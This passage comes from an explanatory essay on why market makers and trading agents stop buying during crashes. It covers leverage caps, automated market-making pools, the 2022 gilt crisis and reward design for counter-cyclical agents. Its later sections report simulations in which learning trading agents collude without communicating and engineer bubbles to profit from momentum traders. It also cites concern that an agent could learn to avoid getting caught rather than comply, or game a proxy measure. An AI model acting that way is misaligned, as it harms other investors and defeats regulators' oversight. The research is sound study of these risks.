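There was little evidence that the fast firms caused these moves. On average, they supplied liquidity during them by taking the other side of slower traders' orders, but only when a single share moved sharply. When several did so together, they took more liquidity than they supplied.

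A market maker has good reasons to treat the two cases differently. A fall in one share may come from a single fund that needs cash, in which case the price will probably recover. Simultaneous falls in many shares suggest bad news about the economy, and the market maker may be the last to learn of it.

The risk of the same inventory also changes. Suppose a market maker holds n positions worth Q dollars each, the price of each has a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of prices has a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the total result is

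Qσ√(n + n(n−1)ρ)

With 100 positions of $100,000 and a σ of 1%, the market maker's risk is $10,000 if the prices are unrelated (ρ = 0), because gains in some shares offset losses in others. At a correlation of 0.8, the risk is about $90,000, nine times as large, even though the market maker has bought nothing more. If this exceeds its owner's limit on total risk, the agent must stop buying all 100 shares, including those with no unusual selling.

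An investor with one falling share can often wait or sell something else. When everything is falling, funds that have borrowed money may all have to sell, just as the fast firms stop supplying liquidity. An average over all extreme moves therefore makes the market look more reliable than it will be in a crisis. A firm that tests its trading agent by simulating a crash in one share at a time could approve the agent without seeing it sell.

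Paying market makers to stay doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied trading in the shares of 37 large French companies on the Paris exchange in 2013. Some electronic traders had signed agreements to keep quotes open in return for lower fees. These designated market makers bought when one share was falling, but when several were falling they sold, and slower traders did the buying.

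The agreements allowed this. A firm had to quote both a buying and a selling price for at least 95% of the trading session, but those prices didn't have to be near the market price. The session lasted eight and a half hours, so a firm could also stop quoting for about 25 minutes a day and still comply, which is longer than the whole fall in the E-mini on 6 May 2010 (about 13 minutes).

The payment was also small compared with the risk. At best, a designated firm received 0.22 basis points on each trade in which someone accepted its quote, whereas an ordinary member paid 0.55. That 0.77 basis point difference is worth €77 on €1 million of trades. If €1 million of inventory falls 1% in price, the firm loses €10,000, about as much as it gains from the discount on €130 million of trades. Bellia and colleagues point out that the agreements offered nothing extra for staying in a stressed market.

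Selling may also have been the right decision. The price moves in the study usually came from well-informed sellers and tended to be permanent, so a market maker that kept buying would often have lost money. The sample consists of sustained falls and excludes sudden jumps, so the results may not apply to a crash that reverses within minutes.

Other studies disagree about what fast traders do during extreme price moves. Sokolov (2017), in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, found in Canadian and US data that liquidity providers generally stayed in the market to profit from a recovery. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) contradicted the 2018 study, finding that high-frequency traders made crashes lasting 1.5 seconds significantly worse in 74 NASDAQ shares from 2008 to 2010.

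The findings may conflict partly because they cover periods of different lengths. A trader that sells during the first second of a fall and buys during the next nine would look harmful over 1.5 seconds and helpful over ten. This would fit the E-mini data, in which fast traders followed the latest price moves and traded against those about ten seconds old. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the same shares and dates.

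### Treasury bonds and sterling

Two later events show that this problem also occurs outside share markets and when prices rise. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within about 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. A 2015 joint staff report by five US agencies found that banks widened their spreads and at times offered very little, while fast trading firms kept quoting, but in smaller quantities. The fast firms also traded heavily in the direction of the price move.

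Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and quickly recovered much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements investigated and found no single cause. It pointed to the quiet hour, when few experienced traders were at their desks, and to automatic pauses in sterling futures. Some liquidity providers used futures as a price guide or to protect their positions, so they withdrew from the main currency market when futures trading paused. In 2010, by contrast, a pause in one market had seemed to help.

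### The crypto crash of October 2025

Cryptocurrency markets never close, so their exchanges have automated decisions that a bank or broker often leaves to its staff. Many traders use borrowed money and give the exchange a deposit as security. Suppose a trader deposits $10,000 and takes a $100,000 position that gains if a coin rises. After the coin falls 9%, only $1,000 of the deposit is left, and the exchange's software sells the position. On a traditional futures exchange, the trader would usually have some time to meet a demand for more money.

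Automatic liquidation is pro-cyclical by design because a fall in price triggers sales. If the exchange cannot sell the trader's position at a price that covers the losses, it draws on a reserve fund. If the fund is not enough, many exchanges use automatic deleveraging, closing the profitable positions of traders who had bet on a fall. This keeps the exchange solvent without a new buyer.

On Friday 10 October 2025, with US stock exchanges closed for the weekend, crypto prices dropped steeply after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The data company CoinGlass estimated that exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions over roughly a day. That estimate relies on incomplete reports from the exchanges, and it includes borrowed money, so traders lost much less of their own. Some exchanges, including Hyperliquid, a large exchange for crypto derivatives, also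 closed profitable positions.

Automatic deleveraging is a particular problem for market makers. Suppose one has bought $10 million of a coin from urgent sellers and hedged by shorting the same amount on another exchange. If the price drops by 10%, it loses $1 million on the coins and gains $1 million on the short. If the second exchange then closes the short through automatic deleveraging, the market maker keeps its gain but holds $9 million of unhedged coins, and another 10% fall would cost it $900,000.

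The market maker can sell the coins, place a new bet on a fall, or do nothing and accept the risk. Selling or betting again pushes the price down further. The market maker was willing to absorb the sale and had managed its risk sensibly, but the exchange's rule turned it into a seller anyway. Unless its agent checks every few seconds that the bet is still open, it may also go on quoting for a while as though it were. Once market makers expect to lose their protection in a crash, they have a good reason to withdraw before one happens.

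Forced selling can spread without this kind of software. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how, in August 2007, one or more large funds that traded shares using mathematical models had to sell quickly. Other funds with no formal connection to the sellers lost money because they held similar shares. Automatic liquidation makes this process faster and lets it continue at night and at weekends.

### Whether firms are right to withdraw

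Withdrawing from a crash is often prudent for an individual firm. To absorb the whole imbalance on 6 May 2010, the fast traders would have had to hold about 30,000 contracts worth $1.65 billion, and they would have lost $16.5 million for each further fall of 1%. The price recovered within minutes, so they would have made a profit, but they could not have known that at 2:44. Danielsson and Uthemann describe the choice as "run or stay". Staying is right unless there is a crisis, in which case it may ruin the firm, and the first to run gets the best price. Each firm that runs also makes a crisis more likely for the others.

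The market's rules can also penalise a firm for buying when almost nobody else will. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 when the earlier price was $40, and sells them at $38 during the recovery. It appears to have made $23,000. The exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale, so the firm has to buy 1,000 shares at $40 to deliver them, and it loses $2,000. Firms told official investigators that they had worried about this when deciding whether to keep trading.

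Liquidity providers sometimes withdraw for profit rather than out of prudence. Quantpedia's *Market Makers and Extreme Price Movements* summarises research by Brogaard, Sokolov and Zhang, who found that market makers hold back strategically during extreme moves, then step in and profit when the price reverses. A firm able to buy after a 2% fall may prefer to wait for a 4% fall. Its buying still helps to end the crash, but investors who have to sell in the meantime get a worse price. It is very hard for outsiders to tell such a firm from one that has reached its limit.

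Defenders of automated trading also point out that human dealers behaved no better. On 19 October 1987, the US stock market had its largest one-day fall, and investors complained that NASDAQ dealers, who took many orders by telephone, had stopped answering. But Danielsson and Uthemann attribute the crash to algorithmic trading, because many large investors followed rules to sell as prices fell. The crash is therefore better evidence that human dealers fail to absorb automated selling than that they would do as badly without it.

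The bigger difference is that the 1987 crash lasted all day, which gave slower investors hours to decide whether shares had become cheap. In the 13 minutes before the pause on 6 May 2010, long-term investors bought about ten times as much as usual, but long-term sellers sold about 15 times as much as usual. Some potential buyers were probably still reading the news. Fast market makers normally buy from sellers who want to trade now and sell to buyers who arrive later. In a crash, they may hold what they buy for only a few seconds, while the later buyers need several minutes to arrive.

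## Counter-cyclical trading as a task for an agent

A firm or a regulator could explicitly task an agent with trading against price moves, even those that last for hours. It is fairly easy to check whether the agent does this, but much harder to give it the means to continue through a long fall.

### How to measure it

The test starts with a horizon, such as ten seconds or one day. For each interval of that length, an evaluator records the agent's net purchases q (shares bought minus shares sold) and the return r (the percentage change in the price), then fits a straight line through the results:

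q = α + βr + ε

α is the agent's average net purchases when the price doesn't change, β measures how net purchases vary with the return, and ε is the part of net purchases that the line doesn't explain. The agent is counter-cyclical over that horizon if β is negative and pro-cyclical if β is positive.

Here is an invented record of 40 seconds of trading.

| Interval | Price change (basis points) | Net purchases (shares) |
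|---|---|---|
| First 10 seconds | −6 | +200 |
| Second 10 seconds | +2 | −500 |
| Third 10 seconds | +6 | −200 |
| Fourth 10 seconds | −2 | +500 |

The agent traded against the price in every interval, and β is −55, meaning it bought 55 more shares for each basis point the price fell. Over 20 seconds, however, it traded with the price. The price fell by four basis points in the first half while the agent sold 300 shares, and rose by four in the second half while it bought 300, so β is +75.

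A market maker can be counter-cyclical when measured over seconds but not when measured over hours. The hourly coefficient depends on how purchases in each second relate to price changes in every second of that hour. Of these roughly 13 million pairs, only 3,600 match a purchase with the price change in the same second. A market maker that buys during a fall and sells the shares over the next few minutes is counter-cyclical within the second, but its later sales follow the fall and raise the hourly coefficient.

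Inventory limits also cap how much an agent can buy when the price falls. An agent that may hold or owe at most 1,000 shares can never make net purchases of more than 2,000, whether the price falls by 1% or 20%. If it ends every day neither holding nor owing shares, its daily net purchases are always zero, and so is its daily β.

The pattern can also run the other way, as with the fast E-mini traders, who followed the very latest price moves but not slightly older ones. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate β at several horizons. A separate estimate for large falls also helps, because thousands of quiet intervals can hide how an agent trades during those falls. Even then, β does not show whether an agent is responding to price moves or causing them. A large agent may look pro-cyclical only because its own buying pushes the price up.

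### How borrowing turns a buyer into a seller

Sellers often arrive before buyers, so someone has to buy in the meantime. In a 1988 model by Grossman and Miller, liquidity providers do this and hold the asset until the eventual buyers turn up. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2007) starts from a similar idea and adds that liquidity providers need money of their own. A trader can borrow only part of an asset's price against it and has to cover the rest, called the margin. The margins on all positions together cannot exceed the trader's capital.

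Suppose an agent has $10 million of its owner's money, or equity, and no assets yet. It buys $10 million of assets each time the price falls by 1% of its starting level, and borrows when it needs to. Its lender caps leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, at 6. These numbers are invented.

After a fall of f per cent, the agent has bought $10f million of assets. It bought them evenly on the way down, so the average purchase has lost f/2 per cent, and the total loss is $0.05f² million. It reaches the cap when

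10f = 6 × (10 − 0.05f²)

which gives a fall of about 5.2%. The agent then has $51.9 million of assets and $8.65 million of equity.

The next 1% fall costs the agent about $0.52 million. Each dollar of loss lowers the limit on its assets by $6 but lowers their value by only $1, so the agent has to sell another $5 of assets, or about $2.6 million for each further 1% fall. These figures count the assets at what the agent paid for them. Valuing them at the current price moves the cap to about 5.3% and hardly changes the forced sales.

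The agent's rule has not changed, but the agent has gone from buying a net $10 million per 1% fall to selling a net $2.6 million. An evaluator who tested it over a year without a 5% fall would find a perfect counter-cyclical record.

More generally, an agent at a leverage cap of L has to sell L − 1 dollars of assets for every dollar it loses. With a cap of 2, it would sell only about as much as it lost. An agent with no debt would never have to sell, but it would eventually run out of cash to buy with.

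Lenders can make the problem worse by lowering the cap during a fall. If this agent's lender reduced it from 6 to 5 just as the agent reached it, the agent would have to sell $8.65 million at once, even if the price fell no further. Brunnermeier and Pedersen give a real example from October 1987, when the margin on a futures contract on the S&P 500 index rose from $5,000 to $15,000. They describe two feedback loops. In a loss spiral, losses from a falling price force sales, which push the price down further. In a margin spiral, thinner and more volatile trading leads lenders to demand more margin, leaving traders less money to buy with.

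Lenders don't always ask for more margin when prices fall. If they know that a fall is temporary and that buyers will soon arrive, they can reasonably ask for less, because an asset that is already underpriced has less far to fall. They ask for more when they can't tell whether urgent selling or bad news caused the fall. The agent may then have to sell even if it is right about the price.

### Investors who leave after a loss

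An agent with no debt can still lose its funding. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines professional traders who invest other people's money. Their investors cannot follow the strategy, so they judge it by its past returns. After a loss, an investor has to decide whether the trader was unlucky or incompetent, and may reasonably withdraw some money even though the investment has become more attractive.

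In their model, a fund that starts with F dollars and invests D of them in an underpriced asset has the following amount after the price changes from p₁ to p₂:

F − aD(1 − p₂/p₁)

The number a measures how strongly investors react to returns. If a is 1, the fund bears its loss but nobody withdraws money. If a is above 1, investors withdraw money after a loss.

Suppose a fund invests all of its $100 million in an asset that trades at $80 but is worth $100, and the price then falls to $72. With a = 1, the fund has $90 million and can wait. With a = 3, it has only $70 million, so it has to sell $20 million of the asset at $72, even though the potential gain from holding on has risen from 25% to 39%.

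The risk of withdrawals also affects what a fund does before a crisis. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, traders may hold back some cash in case the price falls further, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that traders do best with a safety buffer. A prudent agent will therefore buy less early in a fall than its limits allow.

Investors may be even quicker to withdraw money from an opaque AI agent than from a human manager. A human manager can explain why a losing position still makes sense, and her investors can compare the explanation with her record. A language-model agent can also produce an explanation, but investors may have little reason to believe it describes how the agent reached its decision. This is a plausible extension of Shleifer and Vishny's model, but they did not test it.

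Contracts can help a fund keep its money when prices fall. Many hedge funds require investors to leave their money in for an initial period and then give notice before withdrawing it, typically at least a month and sometimes years. Hombert and Thesmar, in *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, predict that funds with stable money should rebound more strongly after poor performance, because they can hold their investments until prices recover. If a fall lasts several weeks, a notice period may do more to keep an agent buying than any change to its software.

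| Possible buyer | What makes it stop or start selling |
|---|---|
| High-frequency market maker | Its inventory limit, often within seconds or minutes |
| Hedge fund using borrowed money | Trading losses, higher margins or withdrawals |
| Fund with no debt and long notice periods | Running out of cash |
| Central bank buying in its own currency | Its legal mandate and its willingness to accept losses |

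### The reward for buying in a crisis

Liquidity providers earn more when markets are under stress. *Evaporating Liquidity* (Nagel, 2012) estimated their reward using the returns of short-term reversal strategies, which buy shares that have recently fallen and bet against those that have recently risen. The VIX, an index of the US stock market volatility implied by option prices, predicted these returns well. Expected returns rose sharply during financial turmoil, even relative to the strategies' risk.

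If plenty of firms had been free to buy, competition should have reduced those returns. Nagel attributes them to liquidity providers withdrawing in a crisis, which lets those who remain charge more. This fits the models of borrowing and withdrawals, although some of the extra return may also compensate for the risk that volatility will rise further. Reversal strategies only approximate a real market maker's trades, and their average return doesn't show whether any particular firm could have survived long enough to earn it.

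A firm with secure funding already has a reason to buy in a crisis, so the finding weakens the case for paying agents to do so and strengthens the case for giving more firms secure funding.

### Obligations to keep quoting

An exchange can instead ask market makers to promise to stay in the market. Such promises, including the Paris agreements that Bellia and colleagues studied, usually focus on whether a firm quotes, and much less on how much it must buy when prices fall. After the 2010 Flash Crash, US exchanges banned stub quotes and required market makers in most large shares to quote within about 8% of the best price for most of the day. But the permitted range moves with the market, so a firm can keep lowering its buying price as the share falls and still comply.

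Firms can also stop quoting when conditions are bad enough, which is when other investors most need a buyer. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 required firms with market-making strategies to sign agreements with exchanges and quote competitive prices for at least half of the trading day. The rules suspended this duty in exceptional circumstances, including volatility extreme enough to pause trading in most instruments in a market segment. They also excused a firm that capital or margin problems prevented from managing its risks prudently.

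The exemptions have a sensible purpose, since a market maker that fails during a crisis leaves the market with one buyer fewer and may have to sell everything it owns. A stricter promise would also be expensive. Suppose a firm agrees to buy $10 million of shares for each 1% fall, up to a fall of 10%. If the price falls 10% and stays there, the firm holds shares that cost $100 million and has lost about $5 million. If this happens once every five years, the promise costs about $1 million a year, not counting any compensation for bearing the risk. The firm is in effect selling the market insurance, and a discount on trading fees is unlikely to be enough payment for it.

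### Pools that cannot stop buying

Some cryptocurrency exchanges have replaced the market maker with a pool of assets and a formula. People contribute coins and cash to the pool, and a program on a blockchain trades with anyone who accepts the price the formula sets. Once the program is running, even its creator cannot change it. No risk manager can switch it off, and it has no lender to satisfy because it never borrows.

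A constant-product pool, one of the simplest kinds, accepts any trade that keeps the product of its coins and its cash constant. Suppose a pool has 1,000 coins and $2 million, which implies a price of $2,000 a coin. If the price on other exchanges falls 10% to $1,800, arbitrageurs buy coins there and sell them to the pool until its price matches. The pool ends up with about 1,054 coins and $1,897,000. The pool always buys as the price falls and sells as the price rises, so β is negative at every horizon. Even after a 90% fall from $2,000, it would still have about $632,000 in cash.

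The pool paid about $1,897 for each of those coins when they were worth $1,800 elsewhere, so the arbitrageurs made about $5,300. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, showed that this loss has a simple form. For a constant-product pool, the expected loss per unit of time, as a share of the pool's value, is

σ²/8

where σ is the volatility over that unit of time. The formula comes from the way the pool trades. When the price changes by a small fraction u, the number of coins in the pool changes by about u/2 of its total. The pool's average price is halfway between the old price and the new one, so on each coin it loses half of the price change. Multiplying these gives a loss of u²/4 of the value of the coins. Coins make up half the pool, so this is u²/8 of the whole, and the average of u² is σ².

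At a daily volatility of 5%, the loss is 0.05² / 8, or about three basis points a day. For a $100 million pool, that is roughly $31,000 a day, or about 11% over a year at constant volatility. Doubling the volatility quadruples the loss, so the pool's promise costs it the most in a crisis. Trading fees have to cover this loss. With a fee of 0.3% on each trade, the pool breaks even when daily trading volume is about a tenth of its value.

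The loss comes from trading at out-of-date prices, not from buying during a fall. Milionis and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who has one coin and $1. The coin starts at $1, falls to 60 cents, and is then equally likely to return to $1 or fall to 20 cents. The table leaves out fees.

| Strategy | Final value if the price recovers | Final value if it falls again |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the coin and the cash | $2.00 | $1.20 |
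| Buy 0.29 coins at the market price of 60 cents | $2.12 | $1.08 |
| Put everything in a constant-product pool | $2.00 | $0.89 |

Buying 0.29 coins at 60 cents each gains or loses 12 cents with equal probability, which is a fair bet. The pool buys the same amount but pays about 77 cents per coin, so it gains nothing if the price recovers and loses 31 cents if it does not. An agent that kept its prices current could buy during the fall without this cost if it was fast enough.

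Milionis and colleagues studied a pool on the exchange Uniswap that traded the cryptocurrency ether against a coin tied to the dollar. Over the year to July 2022, the people who funded the pool lost 6.2%, mainly because ether fell. Excluding changes in ether's price, they made about 8.2%, because fees more than covered the losses to arbitrageurs. The same approach may suit ordinary investment funds. *Mandate without Managers* (2026) reports that, at suitable fees, pools that keep a portfolio in balance have a net loss to arbitrageurs comparable to the annual charge of an existing fund.

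The model assumes that arbitrageurs pay no fees and that the people who fund the pool leave their money in. In reality, the funders can withdraw it at any time. The program cannot stop buying, but its funders can shrink the pool to almost nothing, just as investors can leave a hedge fund after a loss. A yearly average is weak evidence of whether they would stay through the worst hour.

Some newer pools also bring back the inventory limit. They let each contributor choose a price range, for example from $1,800 to $2,200, so that the same money can support larger trades while the price stays in that range. Once the price falls below $1,800, that contributor's position holds only coins and has no cash left to buy more. A pool can therefore look very deep until the price leaves the range that most contributors chose.

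### The Bank of England and the gilt market

The Bank of England's purchases of UK government bonds, known as gilts, in September 2022 show that a counter-cyclical buyer does not have to be fast if it has enough money and the crisis lasts for days. On Friday 23 September, the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, and the yield on 30-year gilts, the annual return from holding them, rose from under 4% to about 5% by the following Wednesday. A rise that large cuts the price of a typical 30-year bond by nearly a fifth.

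The first failure was in a group of funds that helped pension schemes match their investments to the pensions they would owe. These funds borrowed to hold far more gilts than their investors' money could buy. Suppose a fund had £100 million of investors' money and £300 million of gilts. A 20% fall in gilt prices would leave it with £240 million of gilts, £200 million of debt and £40 million of investors' money. Its leverage would have doubled from 3 to 6, and it would have to sell half its gilts to return to 3. Many funds had to sell at once, which pushed prices down and forced further sales.

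Many of the pension schemes were in no long-term danger, because higher yields also reduced the estimated cost of their future pensions. But some needed days to approve a transfer and move cash into the funds, while the funds' lenders wanted it immediately.

On 28 September, five days after the government's announcement, the Bank said it would temporarily buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day. The 30-year yield fell by about one percentage point that day, although the Bank bought only about £1 billion. The Bank had bought £19.3 billion when it stopped on 14 October, and had sold all of it by the following January.

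Most of the first day's effect came from the announcement. Investors who believed the Bank would keep buying no longer had to sell before others did. The Bank could credibly promise to keep buying because it creates the money it spends and faces no margin calls. The leveraged agent from the earlier example would have reached its cap after a 5% fall and then sold gilts for the rest of the crisis.

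Yields rose again in the second week of October as the end date for the purchases approached, and the government reversed most of the tax cuts soon afterwards, so it is hard to say how much of the later recovery was due to the Bank. Its method would have been useless in a crash that lasted 13 minutes. The Bank had five days because the forced selling depended partly on lenders' demands and on decisions by pension trustees. Faster automated selling could have left it much less time.

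### Stability as part of an agent's objective

Central bankers have begun to ask whether trading agents could be designed to help. In her 2026 speech, Breeden suggested that simulations could explore whether agents' objectives might include public policy goals. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), then an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, made a narrower proposal to train agents to follow the regulators' rule book and test them for hidden goals that would make shocks worse.

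Hall worried about a possible future agent, "Flo", that makes money by predicting what other traders will do. If Flo expects more selling, it sells an asset even when the price is already too low. It could also learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, which would give it a reason to make a shock worse. Training it on the rules against market abuse might discourage this, although Hall warned that an agent could learn to avoid getting caught rather than to comply. Even an agent that complied perfectly could usually sell in a falling market, because doing so is usually legal, and it would have no duty to buy.

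A stronger version would reward the agent for counter-cyclical trading itself. Suppose its designer adds $1,000 to its training reward for every $1 million it buys during a 1% fall. Buying $10 million then earns the agent a $10,000 bonus, so it will accept an expected loss of up to $10,000 on the trade. The bonus exists only in training, so it does not offset the firm's real losses.

This term changes the agent's behaviour only when the agent expects to lose money, because it would make profitable purchases anyway. A firm that adopted the term voluntarily would earn less than its rivals. Hall points out that capital moves towards the traders with the best results, so agents with this term would tend to lose capital to the others. Someone would have to compensate the firm for its losses or require every firm to adopt the term. A regulator would then be deciding how much money private firms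 should lose to steady prices, which is closer to a tax than to a technical standard.

How the reward is defined also matters. Hall notes that an AI system will pursue whatever measure its designers choose, even when it is only a stand-in for what they want. An agent rewarded for a negative β over ten seconds could behave like the one in the invented record, trading against every small move while following the price over longer periods. Rewarding it for a negative β over a whole day would prevent this, but each trade would then have little effect on the score, making learning harder.

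Other traders could also exploit an agent that has to buy. Those with bad news would sell to it first, as arbitrageurs do to a pool. Once the agent neared its leverage cap, traders could profit by pushing it over the cap. A trader who bet $10 million on a further fall when the price was 5% below its starting level would make about $200,000 if the agent's forced sales helped take the price to 7% below. Keeping the agent's rule secret would make this harder, but it would give up the benefit the Bank of England got from announcing its purchases. A public promise to buy calms a market only if traders believe the buyer has enough money to keep the promise.

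The hardest problem is telling a temporary fall from a justified one. Suppose a share has dropped by 4%. If urgent selling caused the drop, the price will recover by 3%, and if bad news caused it, the price will fall by another 2%. Buying is then profitable on average if the chance of a recovery is above 40%. A $10 million purchase has an expected gain of $150,000 if that chance is 70%, and an expected loss of $50,000 if it is 30%. The agent will buy at 70% without any bonus, and the $10,000 bonus is too small to make it buy at 30%. A bonus above $50,000 would make it buy at 30%, when the fall is probably justified.

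Buying when a price falls on bad news could do harm. If the news means that a share is worth $90, an agent that keeps the price at $95 makes other buyers overpay, and the price may drop suddenly when the agent's money runs out. The sustained falls that Bellia and colleagues studied in Paris tended to be permanent, so a buyer committed to opposing them would have delayed the move to accurate prices.

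An agent can look for clues, such as whether one share is falling or many, whether there is any news, and whether related markets are moving the same way. But its judgement may be fragile. Hall uses a well-known result from image recognition, in which a change too small for a person to see makes a neural network classify a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. A similarly small change in market prices might switch a trading agent from buying to selling. A supervisor would struggle to tell whether the agent had made a mistake or noticed something real.

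Hall defines a stable system as one that absorbs shocks without amplifying them, so prices can still move. A modest objective based on that definition could penalise an agent for selling faster as a fall speeds up, but leave it free to stop buying or to sell slowly. The agent would not need to estimate the right price, and other traders would not have a guaranteed buyer to exploit. The objective would still cost the firm money whenever selling quickly was the right decision, and an agent at its leverage cap could not comply with it.

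## What experiments with learning agents show

Market records rarely show which kind of software placed an order, so nobody can compare real crashes with and without learning agents. Researchers therefore test agents in simulated markets, where the researchers know the correct price and can repeat the same shock many times. The agents steady prices in some experiments and push them further from the correct price in others. The outcome depends largely on what the agents learn from and whether they earn more by acting alike.

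Most of the reinforcement-learning experiments use Q-learning, one of the simplest methods. The agent keeps a table with an estimated reward, called a Q-value, for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. In the simplest version, it then updates the Q-value of the action it took:

new Q-value = (1 − α) × old Q-value + α × reward

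The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. If α is 0.1 and the agent earns 2 from an action with a Q-value of 1, that value rises to 1.1. The agent starts with no knowledge of how the market works, and it learns nothing about actions it doesn't take.

### Collusion without communication

Traders who know the same good news about a company make more money if they all hold back, because each purchase raises the price for everyone. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $6 more than its current price, and every 10,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 20,000 shares, the price rises by $4, and each makes $40,000. If each bought only 15,000, the price would rise by $3 and each would make $45,000. But a speculator who bought 22,500 while the other kept to 15,000 would make about $50,600, so both are tempted to buy more.

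Human traders usually need to communicate to sustain collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning speculators could collude without communicating. In each round of their simulated market, the speculators are given the asset's value but not the orders of "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value. A market maker sets the price. The speculators store only the previous round's price and asset value, and cannot send each other messages. They still learned to place smaller orders than competing traders would, and earned higher profits as a result.

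When there was little noise trading and prices responded weakly to the asset's value, the agents learned a price-trigger strategy. In the two-speculator example, a rise well above $3 would show that someone had bought too much, and both speculators would then compete for a while. The cheater would gain about $5,600 once but lose $5,000 in every round of competition, so two rounds would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, large price deviations similarly set off aggressive trading that cut everyone's profits. Collusion was stronger when there were fewer speculators and when they gave more weight to future profits.

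It is unclear whether these agents steadied prices. In the example, the price reflects only $3 of the $6 of good news, compared with $4 under competition. The price moves less, but it is also less accurate, and Dou and colleagues found that their market became less liquid. A regulator who watched only for large price moves would miss this damage. Dou and colleagues used a deliberately simple market and describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept, so it doesn't show how much real investors might lose.

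### Agents that plan a bubble

The speculators in that study reacted to the last round. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) examines agents that plan by anticipating the effects of their current actions. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes what such agents did in a simulation that also included momentum traders, who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling.

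When the asset's value rose, the planning agents bought together and pushed the price above the new value. The momentum traders followed, and the agents sold at a profit as the price fell back to that value. For example, if a share's value rises from $100 to $102, the agents might buy at an average of $103 and take the price to $104, and momentum traders might then push it to $108. If the agents sell at an average of $105 as the price falls back to $102, they make $2 a share, and the momentum traders who bought near the top lose up to $6 a share.

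This is the clearest case of amplification among the experiments, because the agents created most of the price movement themselves. They resemble Flo, the hypothetical agent that Hall worried might learn to profit from unstable markets. Nobody told the agents to manipulate the price or gave them a way to communicate. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, planning agents converged on this strategy when momentum trading was strong. With few momentum traders in the market, they would have struggled to find buyers at $108.

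Aldridge and Krawciw describe a related study in which reinforcement-learning traders had imprecise information about an existing bubble. The traders steadied the price in market conditions where they failed to coordinate, but made the bubble worse in conditions where they learned to ride it together. Regulators might therefore prefer trading agents that are bad at coordinating.

### Learning too much from bad luck

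Dou and colleagues found that heavy noise trading made the price-trigger strategy impossible, because a speculator could no longer tell a rival's large order from noise trades. The agents still earned more than they would have under competition because the way they learned was flawed.

Suppose an agent buys heavily on good news and the noise traders happen to buy heavily too. The price overshoots and the agent loses money. It then gives heavy buying a low Q-value and stops doing it, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If good luck makes the Q-value too high instead, the agent keeps buying heavily and later results correct it. Because only the underestimates last, the agents all become too cautious, trade less on their information and share the higher profits that follow. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In later results that Goldstein presented,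 profits were well above the competitive level when noise was low or high, but not when it was moderate.

The same flaw caused a run on a simulated investment fund. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), studied a fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them must decide whether to redeem, meaning take their money out now, or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay each of them, so redemptions hurt those who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

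2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the economy and ranges from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 active investors do. Investors who expect a run should therefore join it, and those who expect calm should stay. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.76.

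Anand and colleagues trained 30 Q-learning agents over 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. All the agents redeemed when θ was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was higher. An investor who expected the others to decide by tossing a coin would have made the same choices.

The researchers then made staying risky without changing its average payoff. The fund earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise left those who had stayed with nothing. An investor who cares only about the average should behave as before, but the Q-learning agents now redeemed whenever θ was below about 0.85. At θ = 0.8, they redeemed for a certain 1, even though staying was worth 1.6 on average if everyone stayed and slightly more than 1 if the other 29 redeemed.

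The update rule shows how this happens. If α is 0.1, an agent that correctly values staying at 1.6 lowers that Q-value by 10% after each default. Five defaults in a row take it to about 0.94, which is below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. At θ = 0.8, any given five rounds have only about a one in 3,000 chance of all being defaults, but the training is long enough for such runs to occur. The agent then redeems and rarely tests staying again, because it explores less as training goes on. Every agent that stayed loses in the same default, so many agents come to undervalue staying at the same time.

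More training didn't solve the problem. At θ = 0.8, the agents first learned to stay and later drifted back towards redeeming. A lower learning rate only delayed the change. Reducing the worst loss helped more. When investors who stayed got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, agents began to stay at a θ about 0.2 lower.

A market-making agent could develop a similar habit. If buying during a fall brings many small gains and an occasional large loss, an agent trained this way might stop buying because of a few bad falls, even if the strategy is profitable on average. Anand and colleagues did not test this. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) reports that Colliard and colleagues trained Q-learning market makers. Those agents learned to deal with better-informed traders, but noisy rewards and limited exploration kept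 them from reaching competitive prices.

The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises the fund experiment, calls the result "lose-lose", in contrast to the "win-win" of colluding traders. The flaw is the same in both cases, but caution leads speculators to place smaller orders and fund investors to withdraw their money.

### Language models in the same fund

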